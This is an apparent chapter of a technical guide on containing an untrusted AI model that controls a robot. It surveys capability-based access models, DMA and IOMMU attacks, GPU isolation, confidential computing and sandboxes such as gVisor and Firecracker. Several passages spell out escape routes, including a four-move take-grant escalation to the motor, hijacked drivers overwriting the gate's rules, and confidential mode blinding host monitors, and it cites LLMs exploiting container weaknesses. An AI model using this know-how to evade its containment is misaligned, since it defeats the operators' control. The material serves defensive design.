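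No arrow in the robot's graph includes a take or grant right, so the model can never gain access to existing objects beyond the two it starts with. It can read the camera frames and write to the request queue. It can also create new nodes and give them copies of these two capabilities, but those nodes have no other access to pass back.

This leaves out the program that started the robot, which had to hold every capability to hand them out. If it is still running and can grant capabilities to the model, the calculation will show that the model could obtain every capability. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting subjects from the matrix before the test if the owner trusts them not to pass the right on, because otherwise the answer is "unsafe" for trivial reasons. If the start-up program exits after setup and leaves no copies of its capabilities behind, the builder doesn't need to trust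 it once the robot is running.

Now suppose the builder wants the gate to log the picture behind each request, and gives the model process a grant right over the gate so that it can hand over the frame. The right looks harmless, since it lets capabilities move away from the model and towards a trusted program. Yet four moves bring the motor within the model's reach:

| Move | Who acts | Rule | Result |
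|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model process | Create | The model has take and grant rights over a new, empty node |
| 2 | Model process | Grant | The gate has a grant right over the new node |
| 3 | Command gate | Grant | The new node holds the capability to send commands to the motor driver |
| 4 | Model process | Take | The model holds the capability to send commands to the motor driver |

The model can now send the motor driver a request for 90 kilometres an hour without the gate checking it. It still can't write to the motor's registers itself, because the driver can't pass on its own capability, so any limits built into the driver still apply. Bishop gives the general rule behind these moves. When two processes cooperate, the direction of a take or grant arrow between them makes no difference, and either process can end up with anything the other holds.

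The third move needs the gate's cooperation, and the calculation assumes that every process cooperates. Bishop therefore also defines theft, in which someone acquires a right that no original holder grants. The model can't steal the gate's capability because it can't get a take right over the gate. So the robot stays safe as long as the gate never copies its motor capability into a node that the model supplied. The shape of the graph guaranteed this before the builder added the grant right, but now it depends on the gate's code, including any bugs the model may find there. A take right over the gate, which a builder might add for debugging, would be worse, because the model could then copy the motor capability in one move without help.

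Elkaduwe and colleagues describe two changes that seL4 makes to these rules. It has no take right, and it lets a process create something only if that process holds a capability for unused memory. Removing the take right isn't enough to protect the robot, because the model could make the new node a process that runs the model's code. After the third move, that process could command the motor driver. Withholding unused memory from the model blocks the first move. Letting the gate read the camera frames from the start would be simpler still, because the model would never need to pass on a capability.

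The rules so far trace rights and ignore information. Bishop has further rules for that, and three applications connect the model to the motor in the original graph:

1. The model writes to the queue and the gate reads it, so information can flow from the model to the gate.
2. The gate sends to the motor driver, so information can flow from the model to the driver.
3. The driver writes to the motor's registers, so information can flow from the model to the motor.

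This is what the robot is for. But the same rules also show a path from the camera frames through the model and the gate to the radio, which could leak pictures of people's front doors. The rules show that this path exists, but not how much data can pass along it or what the gate does to that data.

### When nobody can calculate the answer

The calculation was easy because the take-grant rules are few and fixed. Harrison and colleagues studied systems whose designers can choose the rules. In their model, a system has a set of commands, each of which checks whether certain rights are in certain cells of the matrix and, if so, makes a fixed list of changes, such as entering or deleting a right or creating a new object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. A starting matrix is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can enter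 that right in a cell that lacked it. They proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether a starting matrix is safe for every system and every starting matrix.

Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a head that moves along an unlimited tape of cells. At each step the machine reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves one cell and may change its internal state. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject, and they keep the cells in order by having each subject own the next. If the second cell contains the symbol X, the second subject has a right called X over itself. If the head is at that cell and the machine is in state q, this subject also has a right called q over itself.

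If the Turing machine's next step is to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p, the matching command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It deletes those two rights, then gives the second subject the right Y over itself and the first subject the right p over itself. Every step of the machine becomes a command like this one. When the machine reaches its final state, the right named after that state appears in the matrix for the first time. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can leak could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which was already known to be impossible.

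Tailoring an algorithm to one system doesn't always help either, because a single protection system can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Limiting the number of objects makes the question decidable in principle. But even without commands that create anything, it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so the time needed probably grows exponentially.

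The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people write grammars and prove them unambiguous. They also found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems aren't realistic. Even their simplified version of Unix doesn't qualify, because creating a file takes two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in the analysis of one-change systems, and supplied corrected proofs, but the main theorem still holds.

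Small differences in the rules can determine whether an algorithm can decide safety. Bishop reports later work by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems that never delete anything. In these systems, an algorithm can decide safety if each command may check only one right before acting, but not if commands may check two.

In the take-grant model, it is decidable whether a process can acquire a given right. The model process can acquire a right if some node holds it and a route of take and grant arrows, in certain permitted patterns, leads from that node to the model. An algorithm can look for such a route in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows in the graph, even though processes can create as many new nodes as they like.

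A builder can therefore avoid the undecidable cases by choosing a system with simple, fixed rules for passing rights on. Elkaduwe and colleagues verified with a proof-checking program that safety is decidable in their take-grant model of seL4. Data61, the research organisation that published a later version of that model, notes that the model has no formal connection to the kernel's code. *seL4 enforces integrity* presents a proof of limits on how authority can spread, and this proof does extend to the code.

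### Checking a program before it starts

So far the builder has handed out every capability, but software from an outside supplier may come with some of its own. Suppose a supplier provides the program that runs the model, with a capability for the radio so that the program can send error reports. The program could also use the radio to send pictures, and the builder would want to know that before starting it.

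KeyKOS, the capability system that Hardy's company built, and EROS, its redesign, leave the creation of such processes to a trusted system program. KeyKOS calls this program a factory, and EROS calls it a constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains how it works:

1. The supplier's tools request a new, empty constructor and put into it the program and every capability that a new process should start with.
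2. They seal the constructor, after which nobody can add more capabilities.
3. The builder asks the constructor whether a new process would have any capability to the outside world beyond those that the builder provides. The constructor answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is no, the builder provides memory and processor time, and the constructor creates the process.

The radio capability would make the constructor return yes. The constructor uses only the capabilities to determine this, without examining the program, so the check works just as well for a black box. According to Shapiro, the check takes the same short time whatever the constructor contains.

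A dishonest supplier might provide a fake constructor that always answers no. The builder can rule this out by asking the metaconstructor, the system program that makes all constructors, whether it made this one. When EROS sets up a user account, it gives the account a capability for the metaconstructor. Shapiro concedes that an attacker who replaced both programs could fool the user, but considers this difficult unless the user's own software is carelessly written.

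In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Brunswick (2005), Shapiro said that a "no" guarantees that the new process has only transitively read-only capabilities, apart from those the builder provides. Ordinary read-only access isn't enough, because a program with read-only access to the gate's capability table could copy out the capability for the motor driver and use it to send commands. EROS prevents this with weak capabilities. As Heiser describes them, any capability that a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak too.

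Shapiro calls transitively read-only capabilities harmless, which is reasonable for memory but not for every device. On some hardware, reading a status register also clears it, so a program with read-only access to a robot's motor controller might erase a fault warning before the driver reads it.

Shapiro and Weber published a proof that the confinement check works in 2000. They modeled a broad class of capability systems, including EROS, mathematically and stated precisely what confinement requires. They showed that if a new process passes the check, no sequence of operations lets it affect anything outside except through the authority its creator supplied. The result doesn't depend on what the program does, so it covers a model that searches for flaws as well as one that makes mistakes. But it covers only the design of the EROS kernel, and a bug in the code could still let a process out.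 The check also covers only what the process has at the start, so a builder who later gives the running process a capability for the radio gives it a way out that the check didn't consider.

Confinement in this sense restricts authority but doesn't keep all data inside. A process might signal to another by varying how busy it keeps the processor, and Shapiro accepts that no system can completely prevent such leaks. Shapiro (2005) explains in a later message that capabilities can't escape this way, because no operation lets the receiver turn the information it gets into a capability. A confined process that holds a capability could still use it on instructions from outside, but only until somebody ends the process. Brunswick agreed that this is a big benefit. Shapiro also claims that hidden signals let a program disclose information but don't let anyone steal it. Brunswick was less sure of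 this, because an attacker may be able to use bugs to prompt the disclosure.

The protection against leaked capabilities depends on the kernel keeping them where programs can't access them directly. Shapiro warns that it fails in systems where a capability is just a secret number. The secret key for an online payment service is such a capability. If the model process can read the key, it can leak it like any other data, and whoever receives it will still have it after the process ends.

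## Devices that read and write memory directly

Page tables keep the model process from accessing the motor controller, but they restrict only the processor. Cameras, network cards and many other devices move data in and out of memory themselves, which frees the processor for other work. This is called direct memory access (DMA). A process that can choose where a device writes its data may therefore be able to change memory that the process cannot write to directly.

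### A camera frame's route into memory

The robot's camera delivers its frames by DMA. Suppose each frame is a greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte per pixel. That makes 307,200 bytes, which fill exactly 75 pages of 4,096 bytes, and the kernel has reserved physical pages 100,000 to 100,074 for them. The camera's driver runs as its own process, with the camera's registers in its page table. Without any further protection, a frame arrives like this:

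1. The driver writes the buffer's physical address, 409,600,000, into one of the camera's registers.
2. The driver writes to another register to start the transfer.
3. The camera sends 307,200 bytes to memory, at consecutive addresses starting from 409,600,000.
4. The camera sends the processor an interrupt, a signal that makes it run the kernel, and the kernel tells the driver that the frame is ready.

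The processor checks the driver's writes to the camera's registers and allows them, because the driver is supposed to use the camera, but nothing checks the camera's own writes to memory. If the gate's rules were in physical page 90,000, hostile code that took over the driver could give the camera that page's address, 368,640,000, and the camera would overwrite the rules with image data. A hijacked radio driver would be more dangerous, because whoever transmits to the radio could choose the bytes that replace the rules.

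An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is hardware that checks these writes. It sits between the devices and memory, and it translates the addresses a device uses with a page table that the kernel keeps for that device. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, set out how Linux drivers use one. For the camera, the transfer becomes:

1. The driver asks the kernel to prepare the buffer for data coming from the camera.
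2. The kernel chooses a free range of device addresses, say pages 20 to 94, and adds 75 entries to the camera's table. The first maps device page 20 to physical page 100,000. The kernel gives the driver the matching device address, 81,920.
3. The driver writes 81,920 into the camera's register and starts the transfer.
4. The camera sends its first bytes to 81,920. The IOMMU finds the entry for page 20 and passes the bytes on to physical address 409,600,000.
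5. After the interrupt, the driver asks the kernel to remove the 75 entries.

If hostile code now gives the camera the address 368,640,000, the IOMMU looks for device page 90,000 in the camera's table, finds no entry and blocks the write. Each entry also has separate read and write permissions. According to *Active Access* (2019), the hardware logs each forbidden access and reports it to the operating system, so the robot's kernel could stop a driver whose camera starts writing to forbidden addresses.

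The IOMMU can do this only once the kernel has filled in its tables and switched it on. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) describes attacks in which a malicious device acted during start-up, before the IOMMU was active, and others that exploited bad configuration or faulty drivers. It reports no known attack that the IOMMU hardware alone had made possible.

### What fits in the rest of the page

An IOMMU grants access to whole pages. The camera's frames fill their pages exactly, but most network data doesn't. A packet on an ordinary network carries up to 1,500 bytes. If the kernel puts a 1,500-byte buffer in a 4,096-byte page and lets the radio use it, the radio can also reach the other 2,596 bytes. If the kernel has stored something unrelated there, such as an encryption key or the address of a function that it will call later, the radio could read the key, or change the address if the page is writable.

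Linux can avoid this with a bounce buffer, a temporary buffer in pages that hold nothing else. The kernel copies an outgoing packet there and lets the device read the copy, or copies incoming data out once the device has finished. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* explains that the kernel does this when data for a device it considers untrusted would otherwise share a page with unrelated data. The copying uses processor time, and the kernel must also clear the unused part of the page, because the device could read any old data left there. Kelley posted a patch, *iommu/dma*, in April 2024 to correct how Linux cleared that part.

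Small robots may have boards without an IOMMU. On these boards, Linux can reserve a separate pool of memory for one device's transfers. The driver then gives the device only addresses in that pool, which keeps its normal traffic apart from the kernel's data. A hostile device could still use other addresses unless other hardware confined it to the pool.

### Where to run the driver

A microkernel runs drivers as ordinary processes, but DMA undermines this isolation because a driver that can't write to the kernel's memory can program its device to do so. The proofs about seL4 therefore depend on assumptions about DMA. The table compares the main options for where a driver runs.

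| Arrangement | What a faulty driver can damage | What a faulty device can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the kernel, no IOMMU | The whole machine | The whole machine |
| Driver in the kernel, with IOMMU | The whole machine | Pages open to the device, and more if the driver trusts bad data |
| Driver in its own process, no IOMMU | The whole machine, through the device | The whole machine |
| Driver in its own process, with IOMMU | Its own memory and the device | The driver's memory |
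| Device assigned to a virtual machine, with IOMMU | That virtual machine and the device | That virtual machine's memory |

A builder therefore needs both a separate process and an IOMMU to confine a driver and its device.

On Linux, the VFIO feature provides both. It gives a process access to a device and lets the process open parts of its own memory to that device, while the IOMMU blocks the device from all other memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* calls DMA "by far the most critical aspect" of keeping such an arrangement secure. VFIO also has a mode for machines without an IOMMU, enabled by a setting with "unsafe" in its name.

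VFIO can also assign a device directly to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, sets up the IOMMU so that the device can reach only that virtual machine's memory. The operating system inside then controls the device with its usual driver. People mostly do this for speed, since the hypervisor no longer has to handle every transfer.

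The IOMMU can't always separate one device from another. Several devices may connect to the rest of the computer through a chip called a bridge. Some bridges make all requests from those devices look as if they came from the bridge, so the IOMMU can't tell the devices apart. Others pass data between two devices without sending it through the IOMMU. If the robot's camera and motor controller were behind a bridge like that, the camera could write directly to the motor's speed register. Linux therefore puts devices that it can't separate into one group and gives the whole group to a single owner. In the documentation's example, a user who wants one device has to take a second one with it.

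An IOMMU limits which memory a device can reach, but it doesn't limit what the device does in the outside world. If the builder assigned the motor controller to the virtual machine running the model, the gate's rules would stay intact in memory, but the model could drive the wheels without sending requests to the gate. Direct assignment is suitable only for devices that do no harm when the model fully controls them. *Guillotine*, the design by Mickens and colleagues, rules out direct assignment for every device.

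### What Thunderclap found

*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) tested whether operating systems used their IOMMUs well enough to withstand a hostile device. Many earlier attacks used a device that searched memory for secrets, and an IOMMU blocks that. The researchers programmed a circuit board to work as a real network card, so the operating system loaded its normal driver and opened memory to the board. They tested the board on Windows, macOS, Linux and FreeBSD, partly through Thunderbolt, a type of socket that lets external devices use DMA.

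| System | Use of the IOMMU when tested | Response to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and 10 Pro | None | Protection for Thunderbolt devices, on computers sold with a 2018 or later version of Windows 10 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional security feature | As above |
| macOS | On by default, with one table for all devices | Changes that make it harder to hijack the kernel |
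| Linux | Off by default, with one table per device | IOMMU on for Thunderbolt, and a feature that let devices skip translation turned off |
| FreeBSD | Off by default, with one table per device | None, because its developers did not plan for hostile devices |

The board could bypass an enabled IOMMU within seconds on vulnerable versions of macOS, Linux and FreeBSD. Depending on the system, it could then read private network traffic or take control of the kernel. Several weaknesses contributed to this. When macOS gave one device access to memory, every other device could access it too. On other systems, memory pages shared with the board also held other data that it could use. Linux also let a device's requests through unchecked if the device claimed to have already translated the addresses.

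Another weakness is that a device may still be able to use a page for a moment after the kernel removes the page's entry, because the IOMMU caches recent translations. Some systems reuse the memory without waiting for the cache to clear. Waiting each time can reduce the throughput of fast devices by up to 80%, according to earlier measurements that Markettos and colleagues cite.

The vendors' changes stopped the particular attacks but did not fix all the causes. Microsoft told the researchers that shared pages were still a concern, and Apple's changes left other data accessible to devices. Markettos and colleagues concluded that no general solution protected against hostile devices without a large loss of speed. Linux now addresses the problem of shared pages by using bounce buffers for untrusted devices, which requires copying data. The survey is too old to show how well current versions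 of Windows or macOS would resist these attacks.

I expect the underlying problem to outlast any of these bugs. Kernel developers have spent decades preparing for malicious system calls, but they wrote thousands of drivers assuming that the device would behave correctly. An IOMMU reduces the memory a malicious device can access, but the driver still has to treat everything in that memory as possibly false.

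The attack in Thunderclap came from hardware that somebody plugged in, and a model can't plug anything in. But it could get into the same position by replacing the firmware, the built-in software, of a device it is allowed to use. The robot's model process can't replace the radio's firmware, because it can reach the radio only through the gate. A graphics processor is different because its purpose is to run programs that the model process supplies.

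### Graphics processors

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of calculations at once, so large models usually run on one. If the robot's builder adds a GPU, the access table needs a new entry that lets the model process send programs to a device that uses DMA.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs separate the programs that share them. Part of NVIDIA's software runs inside the process that uses the GPU and has no special rights. The rest is a driver in the host's kernel, which allocates the GPU's memory and passes work to the GPU. The GPU has its own memory and its own page tables, and the driver keeps processes apart by filling in separate tables for each one. An entry in these tables can point to the GPU's memory or the host's. When a GPU program reads host memory, the GPU's page table first translates the address, and then the IOMMU, which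 separates the whole GPU from the rest of the computer, checks the result.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated an attack that defeated both checks. With the IOMMU on, an ordinary GPU program took control of the GPU's memory and then of the host's kernel. As with Thunderclap, the kernel's driver trusted data that the device was allowed to write. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with memory error correction switched off. Error correction can reduce the GPU's speed by up to 10% and its memory by 6%, and they found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with it off by default. They didn't test the server GPUs that run most large models, and those GPUs use a different type of memory. NVIDIA has warned that the underlying memory fault may affect several generations of its GPUs.

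Several users can share a GPU by taking turns, as they did in the attack, or by running their programs side by side through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a server GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the memory and processing units. This should separate users better, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found isolation problems there too. It is safer to give an untrusted model a GPU that nobody else uses.

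The builder could also take the GPU's large kernel driver out of the trusted computing base by assigning the GPU directly to a virtual machine that contains only the model and the software it needs, and keeping the gate outside. The driver would then run in the virtual machine's kernel. Hostile code that subverted the driver would gain control of that kernel, but would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the IOMMU's settings, to reach the gate. Lin and colleagues concentrated on GPUs connected directly to the host, so their results don't show how well this would work.

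### Confidential computing protects the model from its host

Some processors and GPUs offer a mode called confidential computing. Its main purpose is to protect a model from the people and software that control the machine it runs on, which is the reverse of isolating an untrusted model. A company that runs its model in someone else's data centre might use it to keep the data centre's staff, or someone who has hacked the hypervisor, from copying the model's weights or reading its users' messages.

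Gu and colleagues studied it on NVIDIA's H100, a server GPU. The GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. The GPU can't read this memory either, so data travels in stages:

1. When the GPU starts, the driver inside the virtual machine agrees secret keys with it.
2. The GPU supplies a signed report on its identity and state, so that the virtual machine's owner can check it before sending anything. This check is called attestation.
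3. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in a buffer outside the private memory, where the host can see only the encrypted form.
4. The GPU copies the data by DMA and decrypts it for use in its own memory, in a region protected from the host.

Without this mode, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an untrusted hypervisor can read what passes between the processor and the GPU.

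The robot's design treats the kernel as trusted and the model as untrusted. Confidential computing instead treats the virtual machine where the model runs as trusted, and the host's kernel, hypervisor and administrators as untrusted. The hypervisor can still control which devices a confidential virtual machine may use, but encryption does not stop the model from sending a dangerous command to one of them.

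Confidential computing can also make a model harder to supervise, because a host that can't read the model's memory can't search it for signs of trouble. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's confidential mode also turns off detailed profiling and precise timers on the GPU, because these could leak protected data. Supervision would have to come from software inside the virtual machine, where a hostile model might tamper with it.

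Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can still stop the virtual machine at any time. This weakness for cloud customers is an advantage for someone trying to contain a model.

Confidential computing can still help with safety. It makes the weights harder to steal, which matters because a stolen model would be outside every control described here. Attestation could also show a regulator or customer that a machine had started with an approved monitoring program. It covers only the software the machine loaded, so it can't show what the model will do afterwards.

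These protections are difficult to check from outside because most of the GPU's part is closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out its design from patents, partly open drivers and the messages between components. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Their test machine could use confidential mode with only one GPU at a time.

By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run confidential mode across eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, with encrypted links between them. They measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% for well-configured models answering requests, 10% to 13% for training, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. The calculations ran at nearly full speed. Most of the slowdown came from communication, since every piece of work sent to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a step that sent about 181 pieces separately took 2.4 times as long as without confidential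 mode, but only 4% longer when the software sent them together. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, and they assumed that the security worked. Earlier work on the H100, summarised in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of delay.

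A builder who wants to contain a model might get more from running the gate in a confidential virtual machine. A model that took over the host's kernel then couldn't read or rewrite the gate's rules. But it could still stop the gate, and it could send its own commands to the motor unless the motor controller accepted only commands that the gate had signed.

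## Containers, virtual machines and separate processor cores

A model that takes over the host's kernel can rewrite or bypass the gate. The builder can make this less likely by reducing what the model shares with the software that confines it. The four main options are listed here from the most sharing to the least.

| Boundary | What the model still shares with the system that confines it |
|---|---|
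| Container | The host's kernel and all the hardware |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, through fewer system calls, and all the hardware |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor and all the hardware |
| Guillotine (a proposal) | A region of memory for requests, and the devices behind it |

Anjali and Swift (2025) point out in *Locked In, Leaked Out* that efficiency usually falls as isolation rises, because programs that share less need more resources of their own. Researchers have measured this loss of efficiency for the first three options.

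### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which Linux gives a restricted view of the machine. Features called namespaces give the group its own file names, process numbers and network interfaces, so its processes can't refer to anything outside. Control groups limit the memory and processor time they can use. Docker also applies a seccomp filter to the containers it runs.

Suppose the robot's builder puts the model in a container and lets it write a log file. Each write takes this path:

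1. The model process makes a system call, and the processor switches to the host's kernel.
2. The kernel's overlay file system, which merges several directories into one view, finds the container's private copy of the file.
3. The host's main file system works out which blocks of the disk to change.
4. The disk's driver, also in the kernel, sends the data to the disk.

If the model sends data over the network instead, the kernel builds the packet, passes it through the container's virtual network interface and a software switch called a bridge, and gives it to the network card's driver.

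The host's kernel carries out the container's system calls, so the builder has to trust all the kernel code that the container can reach. The builder also has to trust Docker's background service, which normally runs with superuser rights. Docker's filter doesn't greatly reduce the amount of kernel code to trust. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that it blocks only 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls by default. A stricter filter can break software by blocking calls it needs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) gives figures of 15 different system calls for a trivial program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation.

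Models can sometimes escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could identify and exploit weaknesses that the researchers had added. However, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the models discovered no new flaws and failed the harder tests.

Programs that share a kernel can also delay each other. When two programs need the same kernel data, the kernel uses a lock to make one wait for the other. Anjali and Swift traced the locks that pairs of programs shared and found that most interference came from the kernel's memory allocator and the file system's journal, a record of pending changes that protects files in a crash. A model that constantly creates and deletes files could therefore delay the gate even while staying within its share of processor time. Programs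 that make no system calls hardly interfere in this way, so the builder can protect the gate by minimizing its use of files.

Containers add little overhead. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) cites measurements in which containers started and stopped in milliseconds, while conventional virtual machines took seconds. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the kernel's isolation features add minimal delay. Containers also save memory because they don't have their own kernels.

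### gVisor

Google's gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host. *The True Cost of Containing*, by Young, Zhu and colleagues, says gVisor underlies Google's serverless platform, which runs customers' code without their having to manage a server. The second kernel, called the Sentry, is a user-mode program that handles the container's system calls. According to the gVisor project, a separate process called the Gofer gives each container access to its files.

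When the model process opens a file:

1. It makes a system call. In one of gVisor's modes, Linux's virtualisation feature, KVM, intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry asks the Gofer for the file.
3. The Gofer makes its own system call to the host's kernel.
4. The host's file systems find the file, as they would for an ordinary container.

The Sentry also has its own networking code, which builds complete packets. The host's kernel checks parts of each packet and forwards it through a bridge.

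With gVisor, the builder still has to trust the host's kernel, but the model can't call it directly. The container's system calls go to a program called the Sentry instead. When Anjali and colleagues tested gVisor, the Sentry supported 237 system calls from the container but could make only 53 kinds of call to the host. Hostile code would first have to take over the Sentry, then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel through those 53 calls. Even then, it couldn't open a file directly, because only the Gofer, a separate process, can do that. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

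The overhead depends on how often a program makes system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes structural overhead, such as the Sentry's own memory and the longer path that each call takes, from overhead that better code could reduce. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant, writing for gVisor (2021), agreed that the design made the overhead of intercepting calls unavoidable. Most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second.

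Anjali and colleagues found that one gVisor container achieved about 0.8 gigabits per second over a 10-gigabit link. Using the host's networking code raised this to about 3 gigabits per second, but the Sentry then needed 15 more kinds of call to the host, which gives hostile code more ways to attack the kernel. The robot wouldn't need the extra speed, because its camera produces about 25 megabits per second, 3% of what gVisor achieved with its own networking code.

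This overhead may barely slow an AI agent, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a gVisor deployment for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. It also reports 20% to 40% overhead for sequential file reads. Anjali and colleagues found almost no slowdown for reads, but they cleared the caches before each test, so the time spent reading from disk may have hidden gVisor's overhead.

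In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and the models on GPUs in another sandbox. One agent had superuser rights inside its sandbox but not on the host. The GPUs' main driver was still in the host's kernel, so gVisor didn't remove the risk of a GPU program attacking that driver.

In the same demonstration, Perot and Chen asked an agent for a screenshot of a website. The agent's interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. The screenshot was harmless, but gVisor would have let the agent upload a private document in the same way, because the agent was allowed to use the internet.

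### Firecracker

In a virtual machine, the model can have a complete Linux kernel that the builder doesn't have to trust. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to run customers' short programs this way on shared computers. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that provides each virtual machine's simulated devices. The rest of the hypervisor is KVM, which runs in the host's kernel and uses processor features to keep each virtual machine's memory separate.

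A file write inside a Firecracker machine takes this path:

1. The model process makes a system call to its own kernel, called the guest kernel.
2. The guest's file system works out which blocks of its virtual disk to change.
3. The guest's disk driver puts the request in a queue in memory that Firecracker can also read, and signals that it is ready. This makes the processor leave the virtual machine.
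4. KVM passes the signal to the Firecracker process, which writes the data to a file on the host that serves as the virtual disk.
5. The host's kernel writes that file to the real disk.

When the request leaves the virtual machine, it contains only block numbers and data, with no file names or permissions for the host to interpret. Agache and colleagues chose this over giving guests access to the host's file system because file systems are large and complicated. Similarly, for network traffic, the guest kernel builds each packet, Firecracker passes it to a virtual interface on the host, and the host's kernel forwards it to the network card.

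Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older monitor that can simulate many more devices. KVM adds another 120,000 lines. The builder still has to trust the host's kernel, because Firecracker depends on it for scheduling, memory, disks and networking.

If the guest exploits a bug in Firecracker, it gains control of an ordinary process on the host. Before the virtual machine starts, a program called the jailer restricts that process to very few files and, by Agache and colleagues' count, 24 kinds of system call. The guest would therefore need another bug to take over the host. A bug in KVM could be worse, because KVM runs inside the host's kernel.

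Firecracker starts application code in less than 125 milliseconds, but only with a guest kernel that leaves out unnecessary features. The standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds in Agache and colleagues' test. Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for some customers' requests, so Amazon kept a pool of virtual machines that had already started. One spare machine is enough for every eight new machines needed per second, because each takes 0.125 seconds to start.

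Each Firecracker process used about 3 MB of memory on top of what it gave the virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Amazon's smallest customer programs had 128 MB, so QEMU would have more than doubled their memory use. But the 3 MB doesn't include the guest kernel, which takes up some of the virtual machine's own memory.

Disk and network speeds fell more. Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, which limited it to about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. It transferred about 15 gigabits of network data a second within a single computer, compared with 44 without a virtual machine. Its disk writes looked very fast partly because it didn't make sure data had reached the disk, so a power failure could have lost some of it. Agache and colleagues expected to improve disk performance, so later versions may be faster.

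Amazon used Firecracker to process trillions of customer requests a month, which shows that its overhead is acceptable and that most software runs unchanged in its virtual machines. It doesn't show how hard those virtual machines are to escape. Agache and colleagues set numerical targets for memory and speed but called isolation "stubbornly qualitative", and they based their confidence in it on the design and on testing.

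### Does less sharing expose less of the kernel?

Anjali and colleagues compared an ordinary process, a container, gVisor and Firecracker on the same type of computer. Pure calculation ran at about the same speed in all four, so isolation should hardly slow a model that does its arithmetic on the processor.

| Measurement | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
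| System calls allowed to the host | About 350 | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
| Lines of host kernel code run in the tests | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Network round trip (microseconds) | 146 | 149 | 319 | 371 |
| Network speed over a 10-gigabit link | Highest | Slightly lower | 0.8 gigabits per second | Highest |

The second row is surprising because gVisor and Firecracker both move work out of the host's kernel, yet they made it run more of its code than an ordinary process did. Part of the extra code was KVM. Much of the rest was extra steps inside functions that an ordinary process also used, such as additional checks on network packets.

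gVisor may still be safer than a container. Anjali and colleagues recorded which kernel code ran during simple, harmless tests. An attacker in a container can make unusual system calls to look for bugs in code that those tests never ran, but an attacker in gVisor has to take over the Sentry first. Agache and colleagues also cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. The number of lines executed is therefore a poor measure of risk, and Anjali and colleagues call their results only a hint about security.

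Counting kernel calls gives a different result. In a test that repeatedly requested and released memory, a container ran one of the kernel's memory functions more than a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker. gVisor's Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces and divides it up itself, so it needs only 64 requests to supply a gigabyte. A model in gVisor or Firecracker therefore has less direct control over when the host's kernel does this work.

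### What the virtual machine contains

A virtual machine that runs an AI agent often doesn't contain the model. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes small virtual machines such as Firecracker's as the usual choice on agent platforms. Each one contains the program that runs the agent's loop, the files it works on and the tools it starts. The model runs in a separate service that the agent contacts over the network. The virtual machine therefore limits what the model's commands can do to the host and to other customers, but it doesn't protect the computers that run the model.

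Firecracker would also have been a poor choice for running a large model because Agache and colleagues removed GPU support. To assign a GPU to a virtual machine, the builder would need a monitor with more features, such as QEMU, and would have to trust much more code.

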